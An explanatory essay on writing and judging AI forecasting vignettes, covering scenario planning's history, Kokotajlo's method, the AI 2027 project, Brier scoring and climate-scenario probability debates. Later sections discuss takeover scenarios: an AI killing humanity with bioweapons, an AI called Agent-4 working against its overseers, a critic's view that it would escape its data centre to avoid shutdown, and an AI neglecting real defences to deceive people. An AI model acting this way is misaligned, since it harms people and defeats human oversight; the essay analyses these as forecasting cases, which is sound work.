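# Writing scenarios of the years before transformative AI, and how far to trust them as forecasts

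## What a vignette forecast is and where the practice came from

In forecasting about artificial intelligence (AI), a vignette is a single concrete, dated story of how the future unfolds that its author tries to make realistic. Forecasters use vignettes mainly to describe the years before transformative AI, which is AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like*, a history of 2022 to 2026 as he thought it might go. Its entry for 2026 begins, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned."

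In the story, developers reach this point by combining large language models with techniques from game-playing AI. The assistants then do many kinds of paid work, startups form around them, the stock market rises sharply and chips run short again, but the world economy grows no faster than before. Kokotajlo put no probability on any of it. Someone making an ordinary forecast in 2021 might instead have given a 30% chance that, by the end of 2026, at least 100 million people would use an AI assistant able to make purchases for them. That forecast has a date, a test that settles it and a probability that a grader can score, but it leaves out how the assistants came to work and what followed once they did.

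Kokotajlo drew the same contrast when Collier interviewed him for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He said that most people who make predictions name an event, a date and a probability, because a full story is far less likely to be true. He was relying on the conjunction rule, under which a story with several parts cannot be more probable than any one of them.

A vignette also differs from scenario planning, which tests plans against several plausible futures, usually without giving them probabilities. A company deciding in 2021 whether to rebuild its customer service around AI might have sketched one 2026 in which assistants work and another in which they disappoint, and asked whether the investment made sense in both. It would not have needed to say which it expected. A scenario set is a group of vignettes or outlines that together aim to cover the main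 ways the future could go. For example, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* uses two variables, whether AI-automated research brings fast or gradual progress and whether a single developer or many competitors dominate, to build five core scenarios, each with two possible endings.

Many vignettes describe a modal scenario, the course of events, or the year, that the author thinks most likely. This is easy to confuse with the median, the point that the author thinks reality is as likely to fall before as after. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, show the difference. Sources define AGI differently, and a looser definition brings the date forward, so a date for AGI means little without a definition. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15%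 in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The modal year is 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI comes later than that. The median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. The distinction has already caused trouble. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025), the best-known AI vignette, to say that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI when they published and that their medians were somewhat later.

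### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters judge probabilities by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims come true. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives claims a 70% chance, about 70% of them come true. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, because a claim correctly given a 70% chance still has a 30% chance of being false. A vignette without probabilities can't be judged for calibration until somebody assigns probabilities to its parts.

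The usual measure for individual forecasts is the Brier score, the squared error of the probability, summed over the possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the probability given to "yes", and let *o* be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. Then

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)² + ((1 − *p*) − (1 − *o*))² = 2(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a maximally wrong one scores 2. A forecast of 90% scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 if the event happens and 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 if it does not. (Some graders count only the "yes" term, which halves every figure, so scores from two sources may not be comparable.)

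Overconfidence scores badly because a 90% forecast adds 1.62 when it is wrong and only 0.02 when it is right. Suppose a forecaster says 90% about a long run of claims, and only 70% of them come true. The average score is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50, the same as answering 50% to everything. Had the forecaster said 70%, the average would have improved to 0.42. A vignette states all its events in the same flat tone, so a reader who takes that tone as near-certainty will form beliefs that score badly even if most of the story comes true.

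### From invented wars to AI 2027

WikiEducator's *A brief history* traces scenario writing as a professional method to Herman Kahn, who studied future conflicts for the US military at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Nobody had fought a thermonuclear war, so Kahn invented cases for planners to learn from. He called what they gained "ersatz experience", which Axios' *A new science of prediction* describes as help in planning for situations with no clear precedent.

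The fullest early statement of the idea is *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded. It describes scenarios as artificial "case histories" that make up for a shortage of real ones. It also argues that a scenario forces analysts to deal with details they could avoid if they kept to abstractions, a reason that today's vignette writers repeat almost unchanged. The old and new practices differ on prediction, however. When critics complained that scenarios could stray dangerously far from reality, the institute replied that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device". It also advised writers not to confine themselves to the most probable course of events, because history regularly takes courses that observers would have found implausible. This is a reasonable defence of a thinking aid, but a writer who offers a story as a best guess cannot use it, because the story's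 errors then count against it.

*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces scenario planning's move from thermonuclear defence projects to corporate planning from the late 1960s, and calls the method "non-calculative". Its most famous corporate user was Pierre Wack, who led the work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s. WikiEducator credits scenarios with steering Shell through the oil crisis of that decade, but *Scenario planning*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, reports this only as a claim. That caution seems right, because one company's success in one crisis, explained afterwards, is weak evidence for a method. The overview also notes that Arie de Geus, who headed strategic planning at Shell, thought the main benefit came from the decision-making after the scenarios were written. Wack apparently had a similar view. In *The Only Winning Move*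 (2020), an interview with the scenario scholar Peter Scoblic, the interviewer recalls Wack's view that once planners have built their scenarios, they should spend little time discussing the future and turn to what the scenarios imply about the present.

The AI vignette began on a much smaller scale, at an online workshop held on 25 and 26 June 2021 by AI Impacts, a small group that tries to forecast the development of AI. Katja Grace and Kokotajlo organised it. According to the announcement (AI Impacts, 2021), participants would write plausible future histories, criticise the implausible parts of one another's drafts, and revise. They needed neither literary skill nor realistic views to start with. Kokotajlo later told Sun (2025), in *forecasts vs. fiction*, that people understood the task in very different ways. Some, like him, wrote a dated timeline of events starting in the present. Others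 invented a character and described a day in that person's life in 2035.

That October, AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) set out five purposes for the continuing effort:

- to check that abstract views about the future of AI, especially about human extinction or about proposed safe paths, have at least one plausible concrete version
- to develop better intuitions by thinking scenarios through
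- to notice themes that recur across stories
- to fill out the range of plausible futures with illustrations, and so reduce bias in how people think about them
- to keep a collection that others can use.

Accurate prediction is not on the list, and neither is persuading anyone.

Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" grew out of the June workshop but had a more ambitious aim. He described it as the most realistic trajectory he could manage, meaning that he knew of no other that was as detailed and clearly more plausible. That makes it a modal scenario, although the version on the Effective Altruism Forum is subtitled "Daniel's median future". He told Sun that the first draft took a couple of hours at the workshop and the finished post perhaps two months at half-time. He wrote one year at a time, treating each finished year as given before he began the next. He planned to continue until the story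 reached some final outcome for humanity, but the published text stops at 2026. In a later comment on the post, he said that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that he had found the takeover confusing and hard to write.

Other forecasters took up the format. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (2024) describes a workshop where participants wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and then discussed and revised their drafts in groups of three. Nearly all of the 23 people who filled out the feedback survey thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally got more from the writing than from the discussion. The organisers ran a simplified version at a conference late that year.

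"AI 2027", a far larger project, followed on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo had by then worked at OpenAI, left, and founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Kokotajlo estimated that five people worked on it full-time for more than half a year. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it uses AI to speed up AI research, until the plot splits at a single branch point. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the "race" ending first, having reached it without aiming for it, and added a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome as well. Kokotajlo told the podcast of Lawfare, a publication on national security law, that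 with unlimited time they would have portrayed a whole spread of futures. The two endings fall well short of a scenario set, because they share every assumption up to the split and the second was not chosen for its probability.

### Four things a vignette may be for

Across these projects, writers have used vignettes to raise questions that nobody had asked, make an abstract view concrete, put a forecast on record, and persuade readers. A vignette that does one of these well may still fail at the others.

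Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is an example of the first use, raising questions the writer had not thought to ask. He wrote it year by year, and he did not think to ask what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings, or how their makers would react, until he reached a point where hundreds of millions of people talked to them. In a war game for "AI 2027", a player proposed that very capable AI could build reliable lie detectors. The group found that this would change how two rival governments verify a treaty and how a president tests the loyalty of subordinates. A story that raises a question worth answering is useful in this way even if it does not come true, and the lie-detector question would be worth answering even if no such machine ever appeared.

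The second purpose of a vignette is to make abstract views concrete enough to examine. People who argue about AI often mean different things by "fast takeoff" or "multipolar world", and Kokotajlo told Collier that two written stories can clear up such confusion. Writing a story also tests whether a view is internally consistent. *What 2026 looks like* includes a plea from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to write a trajectory that gives world GDP for every year because he could not write a consistent one himself except for a ridiculously fast takeoff. Consistency is a low bar, though, since many incompatible futures can each meet it. A detailed story also doesn't always convey its author's view. Kokotajlo came to suspect that many readers who expected transformative AI to be more than twenty years away found his account of 2022 to 2026 about right, without noticing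 that he thought such events meant AI takeover was perhaps a year off.

Once a vignette is on record as a forecast, readers can later grade its author on it. Kokotajlo challenged anyone who would hold the errors of his 2021 essay against him to produce a vignette of their own from the same year that was equally detailed and more accurate. That is a fair test of relative skill, but hardly anyone can take it because so few people wrote a vignette that year. The "AI 2027" team went further than he had in 2021 and declared, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Kokotajlo also admitted to Sun that the probability of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small". The two statements are compatible if accuracy means a broad resemblance between the story and events, but then someone has to say in advance how much resemblance is enough, because the story itself doesn't specify it.

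Persuasion is the purpose that scenario writers are least willing to acknowledge. *AI 2027* states that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and Kokotajlo told Sun that the content was the team's best guess and did not argue for any particular lesson. He also said that Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. A review in Inference Magazine found two ways to read the result, as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to convince readers of its authors' beliefs, and recommended both. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. This shows that the writing and the subject caught people's attention, but it is no evidence about the dates. The AI Futures Project's next long story, *AI 2040* (July 2026), kept the format but dropped the claim to predict. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence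 until 2040, and it describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

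## Writing a vignette step by step

A writer who wants to predict the future, and not to recommend one, starts from the present and works forwards. Kokotajlo's year-by-year method for *What 2026 looks like* and the routine for reviewing drafts that AI Impacts published later together give this procedure:

1. Set down where things stand now, including the trends that look likely to continue.
2. Write the likeliest account of the next period.
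3. Treat that account as fact, even where it was a close call, and ask what would happen next in such a world.
4. Repeat until the story reaches its end date or its outcome.
5. Ask critics which parts are unrealistic, revise, and ask again until the objections die down.

The first step needs both a list of trends and an account of how people and institutions react to events. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* (2025) suggests basing the story on steady trends, such as better chips and larger training runs, while accepting that each will break at some point. It also lists variables that affect one another, including AI capabilities, security, public opinion, regulation and relations between states. In one of its examples, criminals obtain a leaked AI model and use it for large-scale scams. The angry public demands better security at the leading laboratories, and that security makes it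 harder for foreign governments to steal the next model. A draft that includes the scams also needs to include the reaction to them.

Most of the learning happens in the third step. If AI agents answer most customer service calls in the 2027 entry, the 2028 entry has to start from that change and deal with the staff who lost their jobs and the customers who complained. Kokotajlo kept asking himself what would really happen, which made it painfully obvious to him how little he knew. At several points he kept an event he thought implausible because he couldn't think of a better one and needed to move on. A writer who does the same should mark those places in the text. "Musings" describes disagreements that seemed large but turned out to be slightly different hunches about details that neither side understood.

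Critics are good at catching plain errors. Kokotajlo's draft had most Americans getting their news from Twitter, Reddit and similar sites by 2024. Katja Grace pointed out that this was probably an exaggeration, since many people over 40 still relied on television, radio and print, and he added her correction to the text. But a lack of further objections is only weak evidence that a vignette is realistic, because critics may share the writer's assumptions or get tired of objecting. It helps to recruit people who disagree. The AI Futures Project, for example, thanks Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of rapid AI progress, among its reviewers.

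### Why Kokotajlo writes forwards

Kokotajlo objects that most authors begin with an ending and build the story to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future and aren't arranged to prove a point. Suppose a writer has decided that AI will take over in 2030. Whenever a regulator could step in, the writer needs a reason for the regulator to fail, and can nearly always find one. Each reason may be believable on its own, but the writer never asked whether failure was the most likely result. Someone writing forwards has to ask that, and may reach an ending they didn't expect. *AI 2027* was written forwards to an ending, scrapped, and written again the same way.

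Working backwards is still useful for checking whether an ending is reachable, which was one of AI Impacts' reasons for wanting vignettes. "Musings" similarly challenges people who see no serious risk to say which stable end state they expect, such as a treaty with monitored data centres or several superintelligent AIs under human control, and whether it would come about by default. If nobody can write a believable path to an outcome, that is some evidence against it, though the writers may just have lacked imagination.

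The "slowdown" ending of "AI 2027" is an example of writing towards an outcome. Starting from the branch point, its authors asked what would most likely leave humans in control. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, wrote in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the result contained "wildly optimistic miracles". He did not object to such writing so long as its authors label it as an exercise in hope. That label seems appropriate, because a path built backwards can show what would have to go right, but not how likely any of it is. Planners also use such paths to test policies because they show what success would require.

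### A workshop format

The 2024 workshop described in *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* turned the procedure into a group exercise. Participants wrote five-stage scenarios, reviewed them in groups of three, and then had a third session for free discussion and more revision.

To guide the group discussions, the organisers asked participants what their median date for superintelligence would be if they saw another person's scenario come true up to a given stage. Suppose a reader's median is 2040, and a colleague's third stage has AI writing nearly all the code at the leading laboratories by 2028. If imagining that this has happened moves the reader's median to 2031, close to the colleague's date, the two mainly disagree about whether the third stage will happen. If the median only drops to 2038, they disagree about what would follow. Participants answered the same kind of question about the chance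 that humans lose control and the chance of a good future.

Participants got more from the writing than from the discussion, so Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, thought a workshop with a much larger share of writing might be more valuable. He also thought the event had mostly got people to do something they already wanted to do. The feedback survey measured whether participants found the time well spent, not whether their forecasts improved.

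Romeo Dean and a colleague later ran a modified version for Harvard's AI Safety Student Team. Students read and talked for two hours, then spent four hours alternating between silent writing and small-group discussion. The organisers dropped the step in which participants estimate how likely superintelligence and doom would be by the end of each other's scenarios, and thought the session was better without it. But those estimates show where two people disagree, so a group that has come mainly to argue may want to keep them. The organisers also had students use private questions on the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the scores that AI systems would reach by 31 January 2025 on seven benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. There wasn't enough time for seven, and in hindsight the organisers would have kept about three, covering science questions, software repair and users' ratings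 of chatbots. Forecasts like these give a scenario some numbers that can be checked within a year or so.

Writers with less time can use the fill-in template *[Your name]'s AGI scenario*, which allows 35 minutes for the run-up to the first AGI and 40 for what follows, and advises organisers to allow longer if they can. It defines AGI as AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task while being faster and cheaper, which is stricter than many people's definition. Its prompts work as a checklist, covering who builds AGI first, how far behind the others are, who finds out, whether anyone steals it, and what goals it has.

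In *forecasts vs. fiction*, Kokotajlo told Sun about three-hour writing exercises. After each one, the organisers taped everyone's scenarios to a wall, arranged from the fastest future to the slowest. He said that two people who have written dated stories can look for where the stories diverge, and know when events will show who was right.

### How the AI 2027 team drafted its story

"AI 2027" follows the same basic procedure, with far more research behind each step. For 2025 and 2026, it mainly extends straight trend lines for computing power, algorithmic improvements and benchmark scores, and also uses quantitative models of when particular abilities would arrive. From 2027, AI in the story speeds up AI research, so the scenario projects faster progress than the earlier trends would give. It warns that this part is much less predictable, and that the advance it describes over 2027 could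 plausibly go about five times slower or faster.

When the draft reached the stranger parts of 2027, the team stopped writing and ran tabletop exercises. *Rehearsing the Future* explains that players in these exercises have to decide under time pressure. The version the project offers outside groups takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. It opens in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, this is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", because major governments will consider extreme moves after that.

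The games supplied moves that the team might not have thought of. Kokotajlo said that the team considered turning the events of one game into the scenario, but wrote its own story and borrowed ideas from several. This was sensible, since a single game reflects who happened to play it. The results also can't serve as a forecast of what AI will do. Most games end with superintelligence, but the players start with an AI that is already better than any human programmer. There are always cyberattacks, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have ended in a world war. Harms asked Kokotajlo to compile statistics on these outcomes, which would at least show how much the endings vary when players share a starting point.

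Kokotajlo and Lifland worked alone for the first couple of months before the others joined. The draft that became "AI 2027" dates from December 2024. The largest round of review was at the end of that month, when more than 100 people commented on the draft. The team then spent a couple of months working through the comments and building the website while Scott Alexander rewrote the prose.

The project's own figures differ. The main page of "AI 2027" cites about 25 exercises and feedback from over 100 people, while the "About Us" page cites "more than a dozen" exercises as the basis for the scenario, over 30 runs in total, and hundreds of reviewers. These figures may not conflict, since some exercises may not have influenced the story and several rounds of review could have reached hundreds of people. In any case, they measure effort, and a hundred reviewers can remove many mistakes but still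 leave an assumption that most of them share.

A long production also makes a story hard to update. While the team was working, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI ability once AI does the research) moved from 2027 to 2028. Alexander (2025) explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because it "would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning it moves faster than about four in five of the futures the team considered possible.

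### Choices to make before drafting

A writer first has to choose between one story and several. Writing a single story puts all the effort into following consequences, which is how a writer finds things that an outline would miss. But readers easily mistake one story for a confident prediction. Kokotajlo hoped that other people's stories would fill out a tree of possible futures around "AI 2027", but a contest for alternatives drew only about 15 entries, mostly of low quality. Some skipped large parts of the timeline. In one, life stayed normal until a superintelligence suddenly broke out of its data centre. The Centre for Future Generations instead wrote several scenarios, working out their structure systematically and then revising the drafts using structured feedback from independent experts. This covers more possibilities but leaves less time for each. Kokotajlo recommends an option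 that takes less work, which is to accept an existing vignette up to the point where it seems to go wrong and write a new branch from there.

The length of the periods should depend on how fast the story's world changes. Kokotajlo used whole years in 2021. "AI 2027" uses periods of several months up to the end of 2026 and single months through most of 2027, when AI research is moving very fast. With short periods, the writer can follow one side's move and the other side's answer, but may be tempted to make everything else move as fast as the AI. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a critique that works through the story almost line by line, gives examples. In late July 2027 of the story, people are playing polished video games that took a month to make with an AI model released less than a month earlier. In October, the White House sets up an oversight committee within weeks, faster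 than the critic had ever seen it act. A writer can avoid dates by dividing the story at events, as the template does with the arrival of AGI, but such a story can get the order of events right and their speed badly wrong.

Numbers let readers check a story, and they force the writer to commit to specifics. Kokotajlo admired the AI researcher Paul Christiano's stories of AI disaster but regretted that they gave no dates, durations or figures. "AI 2027" gives many, including a 30% rise in the stock market in 2026 and a 10,000-person protest in Washington. Readers can also check whether its figures are consistent. It says GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ computing operations to train and a coming model will need 10²⁸, which it describes as a thousand times more, but the ratio is 500. However, a guess can look as precise as a careful estimate. "Most Questionable Details" objects that the story has AI speeding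 up algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026 without explaining why it is 50% and not 10%. It makes sense to give numbers for whatever drives the plot and for anything outsiders will publish figures on anyway, and to leave them out of background details.

Finally, the writer has to decide whether to use real names. The 2021 essay names OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind. "AI 2027" invents OpenBrain to avoid singling out any existing company, and places its rivals three to nine months behind. An invented name means the writer doesn't have to predict which company will win and keeps readers from arguing about that company's reputation, but it also weakens the claim. When "Most Questionable Details" complained that the story never explains OpenBrain's dominance, a commenter replied that OpenBrain is dominant by definition, because the name stands for whichever company leads. The claim that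 OpenBrain leads therefore can't be wrong, and readers can check only the size of its lead.

Harms disliked the device for a different reason. He saw OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as close together but different from one another, and he expected them to stay close as staff changed jobs, researchers talked at parties, and companies published results and spied on each other. A story with one invented leader leaves all of this out. When a real person has to appear, the writer can only pick someone and admit the uncertainty. Kokotajlo's team asked people in Washington who would win the 2028 election, found that nobody knew, and had Vice President Vance win in their scenario.

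### Making a passage checkable

Here is an invented passage in the style of many first drafts:

> By 2028, AI has transformed accounting. The big firms hardly need junior staff any more, mistakes are accumulating, and regulators are starting to notice.

Almost any version of 2028 would let the writer claim success. Some junior accountants will have lost work by then, some AI systems will have made mistakes, and some regulator will have given a speech. A second version commits the writer to more:

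> Between January and December 2028, at least two of the four largest accounting firms in Britain announce that they will hire at least 40% fewer graduates than they hired in 2025, and name AI as a reason. In the same year the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, fines a firm over an audit in which staff missed an AI system's error. The four firms' combined British revenue still rises, because clients buy more advice. (The hiring figure extends a trend. The fine is a guess.)

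The second version states who acts, by when, and compared with what, and a grader could settle most of it from company announcements and the regulator's published decisions. Rewriting also raised a question missing from the first draft, which is whether the firms earn more or less once they need fewer people. Parts of the second version are still hard to grade, since revenue figures won't show whether AI led clients to buy more advice, and a firm might blame "technology" without mentioning AI. The second version is less likely to come true than the first because its claims are narrower, but if it fails, a reader can see which part failed. A whole vignette in this style would be unreadable, so the style is best kept for the events on which the rest of the story depends.

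### Faults that critics found in AI 2027

Harms admired "AI 2027" and recommended it widely, but he thought its course of events was "unrealistically smooth" and blamed the method. A writer who keeps choosing the most plausible next step commits the planning fallacy, the mistake of estimating how long a project will take by imagining that nothing goes wrong. Suppose a story has ten periods, each with a 10% chance of a major disruption such as a war, a crash or a sweeping new law. The most likely outcome in each period is no disruption, so the writer never includes one. But the chance of ten periods in a row without a disruption is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one disruption is more likely than not.

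Adding a disruption doesn't solve the problem, because any particular war or law is itself unlikely. Harms saw no way around this. He also thought that disruptions can slow AI down more than they can speed it up, so a story without them will tend to have AI advances happen too early. He predicted that readers would look back on "AI 2027" as too fast because it left out some unlikely event that happened anyway.

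Kokotajlo (2025) accepted much of this criticism in an exchange with another critic, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He wrote that he felt in his gut that reality would be much less "clean" than the story, and that the team had been under pressure to keep it simple and short. A writer can partly correct for this smoothness by stating alongside the story how many disruptions to expect and how far they might push back its dates.

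The other critic was Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In the "race" ending, a superintelligent AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Buterin argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the story gives the leading AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly unchanged, even though the same story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He estimated that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate detection and quarantine threefold, and a modest boost to people's immune systems 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it 18-fold, which he reckoned was enough to stop even measles from spreading. He reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors and filters in buildings.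 The defences would not have to be perfect, because a good chance that the attack would partly fail might deter the AI from attempting it.

Kokotajlo replied that somebody has to build Buterin's defences. He agreed that a friendly superintelligence in a rival company could prepare them in time. The story has no such AI, because no company has learned how to make its AI loyal to anyone, and the leading AI uses its head start to absorb rivals or drive them out of business. The leading AI could then fund showy defence projects and neglect the ones that would stop it. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, doubted that this would work so easily, because employees could ask human experts to list the best defences themselves and grow suspicious if the AI had missed good ones. He also thought that a six-month lead would matter little if building the physical means for a takeover took years.

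The argument therefore depends less on filters and sensors than on how far ahead the leader is and whether any strong AI is on the human side. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would also need an AI that was really on humanity's side, which he thought unlikely in a race. Harms expects a race that close and still expects disaster. The single invented leader began as a way to avoid naming a company, but it strongly affects the ending, so a reader who doubts the lead has reason to doubt what follows from it.

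Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version in three to five pages, with one page on defences people could start building now, one on where the story changes course, and the rest on how the AIs then fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who builds the defences and when, but hoped to be wrong. The challenge is fair, but the original scenario should give readers the same detail about the defenders' side.

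Harms also noticed that the AI in the story is strangely passive. He pointed out that a real Agent-4, the AI that humans catch working against them, would have read "AI 2027" and learned that an oversight committee might shut it down. He expected it to escape from its data centre before that could happen. A writer can guard against both omissions by asking, before finishing each period, what every important actor has learned by then and what each would do about it.

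## Giving vignettes probabilities

People who work with scenarios disagree about whether a vignette's writer should say how likely they think it is. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, and Peter Scoblic describe two camps in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021). Scenario planners think the future could go in so many ways that people can only judge whether a story is plausible, while forecasters think people can estimate how probable it is. Tetlock and Scoblic wanted to combine the two approaches, but several of the specialists who commented on their proposal were sceptical. These sceptics distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where perhaps nobody can.

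Some people who work on AI policy lean towards the planners. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions, so strategists should also use scenario planning. Forecasters can accept that the predictions are poor and still reply that readers will attach odds to a scenario whether or not its writer does, usually with less knowledge than the writer. Climate researchers argued for years about whether to give scenarios probabilities, and their dispute is a useful test of both positions.

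### The dispute over climate scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of 21st-century greenhouse gas emissions. Six modelling teams built them from four storylines about how the world might develop. The IPCC described all 40 scenarios as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". In one prominent scenario the world emits about 30 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100, and in another about 5 billion. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a later report for the US Climate Change Science Program, critics asked how likely emissions were to end up above or below those figures. They also asked whether the 40 scenarios together covered 90%, 99% or all of the probability.

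The climate scientist Stephen Schneider was among the critics. IPCC (2007) summarises the argument that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably do so themselves, without the experts' techniques for controlling known biases. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) took the opposite view, that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios. People on his side held that climate change involves "deep uncertainty", meaning that experts don't know, or can't agree on, the right models and the numbers to put into them. Probabilities from those experts might then misrepresent how little anyone knows.

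Schneider's prediction about readers came true almost at once. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, published in July 2001, Wigley and Raper noted that the scenario report did not name a most likely scenario, so they treated 35 of its scenarios as equally likely. They combined these with ranges for other uncertain quantities, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and ran a simple climate model 109,375 times. The IPCC had projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. Wigley and Raper found a 90% chance of 1.7 to 4.9°C without climate policies, and a 0.6% chance of more than 5.8°C. They admitted that treating the scenarios as equally likely needed more investigation, and gave reasons why some of the high-emission scenarios might be too high.

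When scenarios are weighted equally, the resulting probabilities depend on how the scenarios are grouped. The IPCC's 40 scenarios fall into six groups, three of which belong to one family, A1. Giving each group the same weight puts half the probability on A1, while giving each of the four families the same weight puts a quarter on it. Equal weighting can also mislead readers of AI vignettes. If forecasters publish three stories of fast progress and one of slow progress, a reader who counts stories will conclude that fast progress has a 75% chance, although the count may only reflect which kind people prefer to write.

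Many later users of the climate scenarios also assigned probabilities by counting the scenarios, or by spreading the probability evenly over the whole range. *Global-Change Scenarios* reports that users given a high, a middle and a low scenario tend to treat the middle one as a confident forecast. Many developers therefore supply an even number, so that there is no middle one.

The planners also argued that a published probability could change the behaviour it describes, because a government that reads that a disaster is likely may act to prevent it. But an unweighted story can have the same effect, since publishing it implies that it is likely enough to deserve attention. Another argument was that users need to know only that each scenario is above some threshold of likelihood, and can then look for a plan that works acceptably in all of them. This is right when such a plan exists, but when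 a government has to decide whether to spend billions preparing for one scenario, it matters a great deal whether the chance is 2% or 40%.

*Global-Change Scenarios* concluded that the case for probabilities is strongest when scenarios mainly project one or two quantities and weakest when they are complex narratives, which seems to count against giving vignettes probabilities. But it also concluded that probabilities become more valuable as the users become more numerous and varied, because the writer can't explain the scenario to each of them in person.

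One of its examples is a story that the consulting firm Global Business Network wrote in 2003 for a small planning office in the Pentagon. In the story, ocean circulation in the North Atlantic largely shuts down, the northern continents cool sharply by 2020, and shortages of food, water and energy force 400 million people to migrate. The office understood that this was a worst case. But the text gave no indication of how likely the scenario was, and after the story became public in 2004, newspapers treated it as a suppressed report on the need for urgent action. A stated probability might not have prevented those headlines, but it would have given readers something to check them against. Published AI vignettes can be misread in a similar way, which is a strong reason for their writers to state odds.

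Later emissions do not settle the dispute. Donner (2008) noted that much of the discussion at the time assumed the IPCC's scenarios were too low. Sheehan (2008), in *The new global growth path*, expected emissions from burning fuel to nearly double between 2000 and 2020 unless policies changed. Emissions grew but fell well short of doubling. Researchers working with later generations of scenarios asked whether the top of the range was too high. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* found that SSP5-8.5, the pathway with the highest emissions, was unlikely for the second half of the century.

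If experts had assigned probabilities in 2008, they might therefore have given the high scenarios too much weight, which supports Grubler and Nakicenovic's doubts. But others could then have graded and corrected those probabilities. An unweighted set can be wrong only if events fall outside all of its scenarios, and a writer can avoid that by making the range wide enough.

### What a probability can be attached to

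The exact story in a vignette has almost no chance of coming true, as Kokotajlo admitted about "AI 2027". *Global-Change Scenarios* suggests attaching the probability to a "thick slice" of futures, meaning all those closer to the scenario than to any other in the set. A scenario in which the economy grows at 4% a year, for example, would stand for high growth in general.

To do this with a vignette, the writer needs a rule for which futures count as matching it. Suppose a story has an invented company automate its AI research in March 2028 and the US government take control of it in September. The matching class, which leaves out the months and the company's name, might be all futures in which AI does at least 90% of the research work at some American company before 2030 and the government takes control of that company within two years. A written rule like this settles most cases. Without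 one, readers must judge for themselves which futures resemble the story, and the class has the vague borders that planners object to. A writer who can't produce a rule can still say that one scenario is more likely than another, or that two are about equally likely.

Readers need to know the width of the class as well as its probability. A writer might give 10% to the class just described and 35% to a wider one in which AI does most of the research at any company before 2032. Both estimates are reasonable for the same vignette, but readers who see only "35%" may take it as the probability of the government takeover too.

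A writer can also put probabilities on what happens next at a branch point, assuming everything in the story up to then has come true. The writer of the example might say that, once AI does the research, there is a 50% chance that the government takes control, a 35% chance that it only regulates, and a 15% chance of something else. The last figure is easy to forget because a story with two endings seems to offer only two possibilities.

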